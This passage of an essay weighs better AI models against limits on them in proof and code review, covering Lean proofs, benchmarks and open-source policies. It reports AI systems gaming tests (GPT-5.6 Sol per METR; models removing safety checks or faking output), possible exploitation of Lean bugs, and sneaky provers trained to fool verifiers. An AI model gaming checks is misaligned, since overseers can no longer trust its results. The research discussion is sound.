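Tao treats understanding as a matter of degree. According to Torres, on the day of the announcement he ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about the flow of a frictionless fluid came first, followed by a readable but incomplete one about Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge's Lean-only proof came last. This seems better than asking whether anyone understands such proofs. Rubinstein's and Holtz's drafts have already moved Alpöge's proof up that scale, though it is still far from fully digested.

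The mathematicians who have commented largely agree that the proof is correct. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected it to hold up because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, and thought extracting its ideas would take years. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who certified the proof, said they looked forward to work explaining what was new in it.

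The main dispute is over whether Alpöge should have released the proof when he did. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to publish a proof he didn't fully understand. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal said that what Alpöge released was "garbled" and that he should have written an intelligible account first.

The complaint resembles the OCaml maintainers' objection to a 13,000-line pull request whose author couldn't explain it, but nobody has to maintain Alpöge's library, and computers did most of the checking. Releasing it also let others start explaining and shortening it immediately, when they might otherwise have waited years for Alpöge to understand everything.

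Granville's criticism is harder to answer. Alpöge said he couldn't have produced anything readable, but Rubinstein had a 164-page guide the next day. Even though it was incomplete, it would have been much more useful than a joke about 250,000 pages.

Guu's argument about definitions matters more when people want to reuse parts of a proof. To use the final theorem, a reader has to understand one line of Mathlib and the definitions behind it. But Alpöge's library contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and anyone who borrows one has to find out what its terms mean. Guu calls the result of skipping this work "semantic debt", by analogy with technical debt. In his view, each large library needs maintainers who know what its definitions mean and can say whether an update has changed them.

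The Clay Mathematics Institute requires more than a machine-checked proof before it awards its $1 million prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept it, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the announcement was of "historic significance", but on 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved. The two years had not begun, because a note and a Lean archive on a personal website are not a qualifying publication.

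## Better models or limits on models

Within five days of Alpöge publishing his 17-million-line proof, Sernau's team had used Claude to cut it to about 76,000 lines. If a model can shorten another model's work this quickly, people who struggle to review AI's output might gain more from better models than from rules against using AI.

### The argument for better models

The argument has four steps, and different people defend different parts of it.

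1. Complaints about AI-written work concern the models of their time. METR took this view of its own study of the AI-written changes that maintainers refused, and expected better prompts to solve many of the problems.
2. The faults have shrunk. In the same study, METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on earlier Claude models mostly in code quality.
3. The same progress can make AI's work clearer and AI reviewers better. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions that people could check more easily. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found that the share of known bugs caught by the best AI reviewer rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months.
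4. Limits would throw these gains away. Loker (2026), in *Nobody is going to read the code*, writes that the faults in AI-written code are no reason to stop using AI. He expects most developers to stop looking at code by May 2027, and he wants AI reviewers, security scanners and tests to do the reading for them.

Few of these people would accept all four steps. Loker works for CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, yet he thinks AI tools are "still way worse than humans at generating correct code". Yang and colleagues conclude that a person should keep the final decision on any change with serious consequences.

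### What counts as a limit

People who argue about limits may have very different rules in mind:

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on AI-written work | faults in any AI-written work that contributors admit to | the good work along with the bad |
| A cap on the size of a change | changes too long for anyone to read | time spent splitting up large pieces of work |
| Compulsory human approval | changes that no person has accepted | reviewers' hours |
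| Withholding a model | every harm the model would do | every benefit, including its use as a reviewer |

Banning or withholding better models clearly forfeits their benefits. Based on Yang's tests, if Claude Opus 5 were withheld, a team using Claude Opus 4.8 instead would catch 58% of bugs rather than 72%. Messy code is a weak reason to withhold a model from everyone, because a project that doesn't want such code can refuse it. The case for withholding is stronger when a model could harm people who have no chance to refuse, for example by attacking their computers.

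The claim is much weaker for caps on size. Depierre (2026), in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, estimates that a developer can review code carefully for between 10 and 40 hours a week. At 400 lines an hour, that is 4,000 to 16,000 lines a week, including tests and configuration files, and he thinks most people would manage far less. He treats this as a ceiling on how much code AI can add, but that holds only if a person has to read every line, which may not be necessary if AI can review code.

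But AI reviewers also do worse on large changes. Yang and colleagues found that when a change was one standard deviation larger than average, on a logarithmic scale, the odds of catching its bug were 0.59 times those for an average-sized change. That would reduce a 70% chance of detection to about 58%. Bugs were also harder to catch in changes that mixed several kinds of work, such as code, tests and configuration. A cap on change size therefore helps both human and AI reviewers, and a team can use one alongside better models.

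A cap on the size of each change doesn't limit the total amount of code, because an agent can submit fifty small changes as easily as one large one. *More code review is bad*, an essay from June 2026, therefore recommends that managers stop pushing teams to produce more code. Its author doesn't want to ban AI tools, and suggests using automatic checks to save reviewers' attention. For example, a program that gives first names and surnames separate types won't compile if someone swaps them, so reviewers don't have to look for that mistake.

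Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners disagree about whether compulsory human approval slows a team down. The researchers think it depends on which changes need approval, because requiring it for every change adds delay, while requiring it only for risky changes lets the rest through quickly. Their evidence comes from blogs and Reddit, so this is a hypothesis, not a measurement.

### Faults of training and faults of knowledge

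Loker bases his low opinion of AI-written code on CodeRabbit's study of 470 pull requests on GitHub. CodeRabbit found 75% more logic and correctness problems in AI-written pull requests than in human ones, and more than three times as many readability problems. The study didn't compare older models with newer ones, so it can't show whether newer models make fewer of these mistakes. CodeRabbit also has a commercial interest in the findings, since they could help it sell its product.

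Mark Levison, who trains software teams, cites the same study in Agile Pain Relief's *GenAI Code Quality* but draws a different conclusion. He argues that the faults are structural and that the companies aren't working on them. He blames training that rewards passing tests rather than good design. Rewards aside, he says the security of a line of code can depend on whether data comes from the system itself or from a user, and a model can't determine this without information about the system.

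Companies can change what they reward, and researchers at OpenAI had already tried rewarding clarity in 2024. Missing knowledge is harder to fix, because general progress doesn't give a model facts that only one company has. Yang's results fit this. The researchers tested AI reviewers on public projects and on 800 tasks from two very large repositories at one company, where performance was up to 25.5% lower. In the public projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 23% at the company. A reviewer had to know the project, look at other files or run the program to recognise the rest.

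So the second step of the argument holds better for faults caused by a model's lack of skill than for faults caused by missing information. A team can give a model its documents and rules, but only if someone has written them down.

### Training models to write work that people can check

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, first showed how training can make a model's work harder to read. They gave a model from the GPT-4 family grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Something similar happens when companies train models to write code and reward them only for passing tests.

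The researchers then trained two models against each other in a *prover-verifier game*. A *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* estimates whether each one is correct. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover receives a problem and a role. In the helpful role, it tries to write a correct solution that the verifier will accept. In the sneaky role, it tries to write an incorrect solution that the verifier will accept.
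3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the prover's latest solutions, so it learns from the ones that fooled the previous verifier.

In the version that worked best, a solution that the verifier finds no more convincing than average scores −1. Any other solution scores

> role × correctness × (how much more convincing it is than average)

where *role* is 1 for the helpful prover and −1 for the sneaky one, and *correctness* is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one. A convincing wrong solution therefore earns the sneaky prover a positive score, because two minus signs cancel, and costs the helpful prover the same amount.

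With each round, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The contractors took no part in the training, yet they became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. This is the most important result because it suggests that work a small model can check is also easier for people to check. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were correct much more often than those of the model it started from, and about as easy to check.

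Training the model to be checkable also lowered its accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracy of about 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. A company that sells a coding model would find so large a loss hard to accept.

Kim and Lee avoided the loss by splitting the job between two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single prover, trained much as Kirchner's was, got 22.3% right. Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier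 to check. They also suspect that the single prover did badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution.

Sernau's work on the Riemann proof followed the same pattern on a much larger scale, and used Lean to confirm that the theorems hadn't changed. Ordinary programs are harder to translate safely. A maths problem has only one answer to preserve, but a program has to behave correctly in thousands of situations, and a translator may change its behaviour in one that the tests don't cover.

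### How well AI reviews code

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, CRBugBench, from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. The public part has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the project accepted the change. In the other half, people found it only afterwards. The researchers gave each AI reviewer the project as it was at the time, without saying that it contained a bug. The AI reviewer succeeded if one of its top five comments identified the bug, as judged by a majority vote of three models.

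| AI reviewer | Bugs that human reviewers had caught | Bugs that people found only later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

The right-hand column matters more to a team that already reviews its code, because it shows what an AI reviewer would add. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. The researchers restricted internet access so that the models couldn't look up the fixes, and an audit found no cheating. But the researchers also describe a run in which Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, so the restriction was incomplete.

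Part of the improvement comes from longer reviews. Opus 5 made about six comments on each change, while Opus 4.6 made about two. If a developer reads only the top comment, the share of bugs caught rises from 36% with Opus 4.6 to 42% with Opus 5, a gain of 6 percentage points instead of 24. Most of the gain therefore depends on someone reading the later comments.

Other benchmarks give lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI reviewers on 174 bugs from Python projects, and the best found about a third. All of these bugs had escaped the original review. GPT-5-mini, which both studies tested, found 33.7% of them when it could revise its own review, and 33.4% of the bugs in CRBugBench that people had found only later. The two studies therefore agree well, and Yang's higher figures come from stronger models and from the easier half of the tasks.

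The *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) measures whether tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review raise the same issues as human reviewers. The tools raised about 40% of those issues. A tool gets no credit for a real bug that the human reviewers missed, so this figure understates what AI reviewers can do. For example, Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean while using GPT-5.6 for code review, although many experts had worked on Lean.

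False alarms are harder to measure than missed bugs. Every change in CRBugBench contains a known bug, and Yang and colleagues didn't count how many of the other comments were wrong. *CR-Bench* (2026), the first version of Pereira's benchmark, describes a trade-off in which a cautious reviewer misses serious faults and a thorough one gives developers too many comments they can't use.

Pereira and colleagues also measured how many comments were useful, meaning that they identified the known bug or made another valid suggestion. For Google's Gemini Code Assist, 78% of comments were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Asking developers whether they liked the comments would therefore have given a team a very misleading picture of how many bugs the tool caught. Experts also often disagree about which comments are useful. When three developers labelled 60 comments, the agreement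 between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

An accurate AI reviewer doesn't necessarily make people better reviewers. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The experiment used earlier models, but its results are a reason to measure how well people and the model review together, not only how well the model reviews alone.

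### Counting the faults that escape

Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month and 10 of them contain a fault. Reviewers catch 60% of the faults, so 4 escape. The team then adopts a better model, which produces 500 changes a month at half the fault rate, or 25 faults. The reviewers have no more time than before, so they still read only 100 changes carefully. Those contain 5 faults, of which the reviewers catch 3. The other 22 escape, compared with 4 before the team adopted the better model.

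If *f* is the share of changes with a fault, the number that escape is

> 500*f* − 0.6 × 100*f* = 440*f*

To bring this back to 4, *f* would have to fall to about 0.9%, an eleventh of its original 10%, or an AI reviewer would have to catch 18 (82%) of the 22 faults that people miss.

Opus 5 isn't that good, but it would make a large difference. Of the 22 faults, 20 are in changes that nobody had time to read. People would have caught 12 of those if they had read them, so Opus 5's rate of 79.6% is a reasonable guess for these. Its rate of 64.2% suits the other 10. On that basis, 6 faults escape. The same calculation for other choices gives:

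| What the team does | Changes | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | 100 | 4 |
| Adopts the better model | 500 | 22 |
| Adds a reviewer as good as Opus 4.6 | 500 | 11 |
| Adds a reviewer as good as Opus 5 | 500 | 6 |
| Limits the number of changes, with no AI reviewer | 140 | 4 |
| Limits the number of changes and adds a reviewer as good as Opus 5 | 350 | 4 |

These figures make a stronger case for better models than the 22 escaped faults might suggest. Replacing the February reviewer with the July one nearly halves the number of faults that escape. With the July reviewer, a team that accepts at most 4 escaped faults can make 350 changes instead of 140. But that team still needs a limit, or a model with a fault rate of about 3.3% instead of 5%.

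Before AI, 4% of the team's changes brought an undetected fault. With five times the output and Opus 5 as a reviewer, 1.2% do, but the monthly total rises from four faults to six. A team that gets five times as much useful work might well accept the two extra faults, at least in software where a fault is only a nuisance. In software that controls aircraft, the total matters more than the rate.

The example favors AI because it assumes that developers fix every fault the AI reviewer reports and uses detection rates from public projects. Rates were lower at the company Yang studied. The example also leaves out false alarms. One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues puts CodeRabbit's false-positive rate at 15%. If that means it flags 15% of sound changes, the team would get 71 false alarms a month while catching 16 extra faults. Someone has to look into each alarm, and the reviewers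 have no spare hours.

### When author and reviewer share blind spots

The detection rates may also be lower when a model reviews AI-written code. The changes in CRBugBench go back to 2015, so people wrote many of them. If a model writes a bug because it misunderstands a library, another copy of the model reviewing the code is likely to share the misunderstanding. Yang's benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens.

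It does show models making the same mistake. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the description of the change both described what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its standard of correct code and looked for problems elsewhere in the file. An AI author that writes confident descriptions of its own changes could routinely mislead an AI reviewer in this way.

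Yang and colleagues found that reviewing code with models from different companies did not catch more bugs than using one model three times. They had GPT-5.6 Sol combine three independent reviews into one. When all three came from the same model, the combined review caught 68.0% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 53.6% of those that people found later. When the three came from different models by Anthropic and OpenAI, it caught 66.8% and 52.8%. Either the models miss many of the same bugs, or GPT-5.6 Sol discarded good comments when it combined the reviews.

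In Kirchner's experiment, the training worked when the verifier was between about a sixtieth and a thousandth of the prover's size. When the two were the same size, the prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't get better at resisting tricks. The researchers suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they couldn't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

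Human and AI reviewers differ more in what they catch. In Yang's data, human reviewers had 2.7 times the odds of catching a maintainability problem, while AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs and bugs that made software unreliable. A team with few hours for review should therefore spend them on design and leave more of the search for bugs to AI.

Another reply to the objection is to rely less on opinions about code and more on running it, because a program's behaviour doesn't depend on either model's assessment of it. In Yang's tests, only 8% of the AI reviewers' actions ran any code. Nearly all the reviewers opened the file that contained the bug, but only 56% identified it, so those that missed it had usually read the code without understanding it. In one case where a reviewer did run something, Opus 5 installed the necessary tools and wrote a small test to prove that a file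 was missing from the finished software.

### Models that game their tests

Tests are independent evidence only if the code's author hasn't found a way round them. METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had gamed tests in its evaluation, and METR did not consider its measurements of the model's abilities robust. In training, a model gets the same reward for exploiting a loophole as for a real solution. Levison cites an IEEE Spectrum article by Jamie Twiss describing recent models that dealt with a simple error by removing safety checks or producing fake output, so that the program no longer crashed.

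This is a serious objection to the argument from progress. A more capable model makes fewer honest mistakes but is also better at finding loopholes, so a rising test score could reflect either. A company that trains its AI reviewers on the same tests would pass the error on to the reviewers.

One defence is to keep some tests where the agent can't see or edit them, as a team should also do with a Lean project's list of permitted axioms. Another is to train the checker against a model that tries to fool it. Kirchner's verifiers became harder to fool with this training, and larger ones resisted better. But until round 4, late in the training, two of the three kinds of attack the researchers tried could still fool a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size. The researchers also describe their set of attacks as far from complete.

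A cap on the size of a model's code won't stop the model from gaming a test, but it leaves fewer lines in which to hide the cheating. Gaming is a better reason than messy code for a developer to delay a release, because a developer that can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or cheating doesn't know how capable its model is.

### Who understands the system and who answers for it

Even code without faults can leave a team worse off if nobody understands it. Practitioners quoted by Agarwal and colleagues describe a cycle in which too much code leads to shallow reviews, reviewers learn little about the system, and they then do a worse job on the next change. Some add that programmers who no longer write code will lose the skill to judge it. AI reviewers could speed up the cycle by removing occasions for senior colleagues to explain things to junior ones.

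Monperrus's reply, that AI can spread this knowledge better than a busy colleague, will become more convincing as models improve. But a written explanation is less help during an emergency, when a team has to know quickly which part of a system to suspect. *More code review is bad* suggests a precaution that takes little effort, in which the programmer writes a rough outline of the program before the AI fills in the details. The programmer then knows the design and can see where the finished code departs from it. But this objection rests only on plausible accounts, because nobody has measured how much understanding a team needs or how quickly the team loses it.

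However good models become, nobody can sue one, fine it or take away its licence, so a person or a company has to answer for what it writes. This is a good reason to make a named person responsible for each important change, but a weaker reason to make that person read every line, because companies already answer for code that no manager has read.

Putting a person's name on a change helps only if it affects what that person does. One practitioner said that some teams get better reviews because they ban "the AI did it" as an excuse. Reymont accepted responsibility for his 13,000 lines of OCaml but still couldn't explain them. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis warns that people who work with automated advice tend to accept its mistakes and overlook whatever it omits. A person who must approve a change after an AI reviewer has passed it may therefore add little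 beyond a signature. Compulsory approval works best when the approver has time to examine the change and disagree.

### A bet on a false proof

Lean proofs are the strongest case for letting AI produce work that nobody reads, and two specialists have bet $256 on whether better models will defeat the checks. Max, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years and also works in computer security, is betting that they will. Thomas, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean for the Mathlib Initiative, is betting that they won't. Max wins if all of this happens within a year:

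- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof, for instance of an important result, and it passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine it and discuss it on the community's forum.
- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed, either because of a subtle misstatement or because it exploits a bug.

Max's main reason is that companies have a strong incentive to train models on Lean, which gives a clear reward for every accepted proof, and this kind of training has repeatedly taught models to cheat. He notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its researchers looked for the soundness bugs it reported in September or found them because a model was already exploiting them. He also distrusts all guarantees because of his experience in security. Some attacks exploit the physics of memory chips, which no proof about software takes into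 account.

Thomas agrees with much of this. He expects people to find more bugs in Lean and some model to exploit one. But he doubts the exploit would go undetected through two days of expert examination. Experts can safely load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways. A trick that gets past the kernel would probably show up as odd in some other check, as the false definition in the Collatz proof did in Lean's frontend. Programs that interfere with Lean also have to use distinctive commands, which a text search can often find.

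He worries more about a small trick inside a huge proof, and he admits that he has thought less about errors in the statement that everyone trusts. Those errors may be Max's best chance. They don't require a bug in Lean, and a reader who examines the exported file won't find them without knowing what the definitions should be. Gouëzel caught one such error, a confusion of smooth functions with analytic ones.

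Max wins only if somebody discovers the flaw, so in the worst case, a false proof that fooled everyone for the whole year would make Thomas look right. Both men want AI companies to be careful when they train models on Lean and to help fund the people who maintain its kernel and are trying to prove it correct.

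## Which review standards to keep

Software maintainers have to decide what to accept now, without waiting for better models or the result of a bet. By late 2026, many projects had written rules for AI-written contributions. Some refused them, and others accepted them if a person disclosed the AI's part and took responsibility for the result. By then, some companies no longer had a colleague read every change.

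### Projects that refuse AI-written work

The *AI policy* (2024) of Gentoo, a version of Linux, bars contributors from submitting anything "created with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools". The project's council adopted the ban because copyright law on AI output was unsettled, plausible but meaningless submissions would take reviewers an unfair amount of effort, and the AI industry raised ethical problems such as its use of energy and of other people's work. The council said it could reconsider if someone made the case for a tool without these problems, but the ban was still in place in November 2025.

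On 11 November 2026, the website Open Source Says No listed 22 projects that ban AI contributions. The maintainers of QEMU, a program that imitates one computer on another, "DECLINE any contributions which are believed to include or derive from AI generated content". The rule for the programming language Zig is "No LLMs for patches / pull requests". The stb project, a set of small C libraries, also refuses bug reports that AI has analysed. The maintainers of a list of add-ons for Claude refuse AI-assisted pull requests because they were receiving too many.

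Some of these bans are aimed more at outside contributors than at AI-written code. The search engine Meilisearch bans AI content only in "external contributions". System76's COSMIC, a Linux desktop, used to accept AI-written code if contributors disclosed it, but banned it in autumn 2026, according to Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests*. Jeremy Soller of System76 explained that first-time contributors were sending unplanned AI-written changes, which the team rarely accepted but still had to review.

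A ban on AI-written code saves review time because maintainers can close a pull request without judging the code. But the project loses good work from everyone who obeys the ban, and it can't easily catch those who don't. GitHub now offers a blunter option that lets only approved collaborators open pull requests, so maintainers don't have to guess who used AI (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*).

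### Projects that want disclosure and a responsible person

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* allow AI-written work on conditions. Contributors should name their tools, explain how they tested the change, and include the prompts if a few prompts produced most of the code. They are "expected to understand and to be able to defend everything" they submit. A maintainer may ask for extra testing, review the change later than human-written ones, or reject it outright. Dave Hansen, who wrote up the guidelines in January, told other Linux kernel developers (2026) that the document only clarified what they already expected of each other.

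The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Kernel changes carry a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies the right to submit the code. AI agents "MUST NOT" add this line, because only a human can legally certify this. An AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug must try to reproduce it, then fix it and test the fix, but it must never send anything to the maintainers itself.

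Developers have argued over how much to disclose. The kernel project originally asked for a tag with the AI tool's name and version. Christian Brauner objected that this gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and almost no information to reviewers. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed Brauner's shorter tag, `Assisted-by: LLM`, and reported that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting changes. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording what the AI had done, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. That would help a reviewer more than a model's name, because tests that a person wrote independently provide a check that an AI author's own tests don't.

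The short tag was in the rules on 7 September but has probably been removed since. The copy on the Linux kernel's documentation site has no section on attribution, and *Reddit's r/opensource bans AI-made and AI-focused projects, also bans non-English speakers*, in Tom's Hardware, reported in October that the policy "initially" introduced one.

LLVM, where a participant had warned that reviewers would burn out, now requires "a human in the loop". Contributors must read all AI-generated code and text before they ask anyone else to, label substantial amounts of it, and be able to answer questions about it. They can't let agents post without human approval. They also can't use AI on tasks labelled "good first issue", which the project reserves for newcomers to learn from. This last restriction protects the supply of people who will know the project well enough to review it later, which no check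 of the code can do.

LLVM's general test is whether a contribution will benefit the project enough to justify the time spent reviewing it. Maintainers can label a contribution that fails *extractive*, and if its author doesn't improve the contribution, moderators can lock the discussion. The project adopted these rules after receiving more AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*.

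Mathlib doesn't ban AI-written code either, but its maintainers discourage people who don't want to learn Lean from contributing. Contributors must disclose which tools they used and how, and be able to vouch for every line. The maintainers warn in their guide that, as of March 2026, AI-written code still fell far short of Mathlib's standards for generality, style and fit with the rest of the library. They dated this assessment, so readers can see that it may not apply to models from late 2026.

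Other projects are undecided or more welcoming. Debian's developers debated a rule in February and March 2026 but didn't adopt one (Brockmeier, 2026, *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions*). Linebender, a group of graphics projects, shares COSMIC's complaint about review time but doesn't want a complete ban, because agents can produce high-quality code.

### What companies do

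Companies' rules are harder to compare because few companies publish them. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026) describes teams in which an AI reviewer makes a first pass and a person still has to approve the change. Osmani recommends that developers explain what a change is for, show proof that it works, say how risky it is and which parts AI wrote, and point reviewers to one or two places that need human judgement. He argues that developers who can't do this don't understand the change well enough to ask for approval.

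Some organizations still require a person to read every line of AI-written code. In a survey reported in LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), 38% of the respondents who work this way said they spend more time on review than before.

The mid-sized company that He and colleagues studied has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2026, 32% of its pull requests had no human review. The company merged about 85% of all pull requests, so it merged at least 17% of the total without human review. Developers may have read what their own agents wrote, but we can't tell from the study. Peter Steinberger, whom Osmani quotes as an example of a developer working alone, says "most code I don't read".

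### What each standard is worth

Most of these rules combine a few basic standards, which protect different things:

| Standard | What it protects | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes | the chance of finding faults | time to split up the work | good: people and AI reviewers both do worse on large changes |
| Disclosure | the reviewer's choice of how closely to look | suspicion of honest contributors | weak: mostly opinion |
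| A named person answerable for the change | understanding and later repairs | that person's time | mixed: people accept responsibility for code they can't explain |
| Human reading of specifications and tests | whether the request was right | effort to write them precisely | individual cases, such as misstated theorems |
| Independent automated checks | whether the work does what the specification requires | computing time and false alarms | strong for formal proofs, moderate for AI reviewers |
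| Staged release with a way to undo it | most users, if the other checks fail | a slower release, and harm to the first users | indirect: revert rates show only the faults people noticed |
| Full human reading | all four purposes of review | about 5 hours per 1,000 lines | fair: careful reviewers still miss many faults |

*Small changes* give the most benefit for the effort, because they help every kind of reviewer and take little work. The *AI contribution policy* of Graphite, a graphics editor, limits code from AI chat tools to snippets of under 40 lines. Such a low limit makes sense for strangers' work but would be a nuisance for a team that knows its own code. It can also hide a bad design, since twenty small changes may each look fine if no one reads them together.

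*Disclosure* of AI use takes seconds, and there are two reasons to think it helps. Mathlib's maintainers point out that AI tools make different mistakes from people, so a reviewer who knows AI was used can look for those mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues also propose that reviewers are less careful with polished code but more careful when they suspect AI wrote it, although they based this on programmers' online posts and didn't test it.

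Disclosure also penalizes honest contributors. On a Haskell mailing list, the objection was that people who disclose AI use get stricter reviews because nobody trusts them. One reply was that reviewers need the context and that withholding it is "simply poor collaboration". Both sides have a point, but no other safeguard should depend on disclosure, because the people most likely to send careless work are also the most likely to hide how they made it. At curl, such contributors stopped declaring AI use after three or four reports.

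*A named person* gives later maintainers someone to ask, but that person may also be the only one who has read the code. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had launched the agent, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent review. Naming someone also doesn't prevent malicious changes. Chiang points out that the backdoor in the compression tool xz and the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through JavaScript packages, both reached users through accounts that other developers already trusted. A second person therefore needs to review changes to anything an attacker would want to alter.

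*Reading specifications and tests* matters most when the same agent wrote the tests and the code, because one misunderstanding can affect both. In the payroll example, a reader who asked "What if two people earn the same amount?" would have found the bug without reading the sorting function.

*Automated checks* count as independent only if the agent can't edit them. They can also shift work from the maintainer to the contributor. LLVM's example of a good AI-assisted contribution includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimization preserves a program's behaviour. Similarly, the kernel's rule about reproducing bugs lets a maintainer run the reproduction instead of studying a long report.

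*Staged release* means giving a change to a few users first and watching for trouble. If a shop with 200,000 customers releases a faulty page to 1% of them, 2,000 people see it before someone undoes the change. Staged release works well for crashes but badly for faults that nobody notices, and undoing a change doesn't recover stolen data.

*Full human reading* is the only standard that serves all four purposes, but if a team requires it everywhere, reviewers will soon start skimming. Teams should require it only for code where a missed fault would do serious or permanent harm.

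### A colour change and an access rule

Suppose an online shop asks an agent for two changes. The first gives the website new colours and alters 1,200 lines in 60 style files. The second lets support staff issue refunds, which previously only managers could do. It alters six lines, five of them tests, and this is the other one:

```
return user.role in ["manager", "support"]
```

The line is in a function called `is_trusted`. The new tests confirm that support staff can issue refunds and that customers can't. But the shop also uses `is_trusted` to decide who may change the bank account that receives its income. After the change, anyone who works in support or steals a support worker's password can redirect that income.

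| Standard | Colour change | Access change |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes | no need to split it, because the edits are all alike | already small |
| Disclosure | a short note | a note that says who wrote the tests |
| Named person | whoever asked for the new design | someone who knows the payment system, and a second approver |
| Specification and tests | a person looks at the main pages | a person lists who should gain which permission |
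| Automated checks | text is readable, and only style files changed | permissions before and after, and a security scan |
| Staged release | 1% of visitors first, with an undo button | useful, but it won't bring back stolen money |
| Full human reading | no | yes, including every place that uses the function |

Reading all 1,200 lines of the colour change would take at least three hours and reveal very little. Web accessibility guidelines require normal text to have a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. On white, the grey `#777777` just fails and `#767676` just passes. A person reading the style files would hardly notice the difference, but a program can calculate the contrast for every page.

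Requiring people to read every line would therefore waste three hours on the colours, while exempting small changes from review would let support staff redirect the shop's income. A size limit alone would send the harmless change to review and exempt the dangerous one, because the harmless change is 200 times as long.

Under Osmani's rule, a person must consider how someone might attack any code that handles logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input, and the code must also pass a security tool's checks. One practitioner whom Agarwal and colleagues quote would go further and have a human write such code. That seems unnecessary if a competent person reads the code, and human-written code would need the same review.

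The shop should also have a program decide which rule applies to each change, based on which files changed and a list that the agent can't edit. The author's description isn't enough, because an agent could add a line to the login page in a change it describes as a colour change.

### Reading the intent instead of the code

Some people think reviewers should stop reading most code and instead review what the program is meant to do. In the approach LeadDev describes, people check plans, constraints and acceptance criteria before an agent writes any code.

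The best argument for having people review plans and specifications is that it uses them where machines can't replace them. No tool can determine whether support staff should be issuing refunds. Correcting a two-page plan takes minutes, but fixing the same mistake after an agent has written 5,000 lines of code may mean starting again. This approach can work well for Lean proofs, because someone who has checked the statement and its definitions can leave checking the proof to the kernel. Charity Majors of Honeycomb, which sells monitoring tools, would also rely on watching how software behaves once people are using it.

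The access change is a good argument against it. The request was sensible and the tests matched it, but the code did something the request never mentioned. A plan usually states what a program should do and leaves out most of what it shouldn't. Monitoring might not have revealed the problem either, since a support worker changing bank details triggers no error message.

People who read only plans also understand the program less. Agarwal and colleagues propose that a focus on intent increases *comprehension debt*, the gap between what a system does and what its team understands, even if the reviewers are careful. One programmer in their data said, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish". Greg Foster told Osmani that shipping code no colleague has read or understood is "a huge risk". Foster's company, also called Graphite, sells code-review tools, but his objection doesn't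 depend on that commercial interest.

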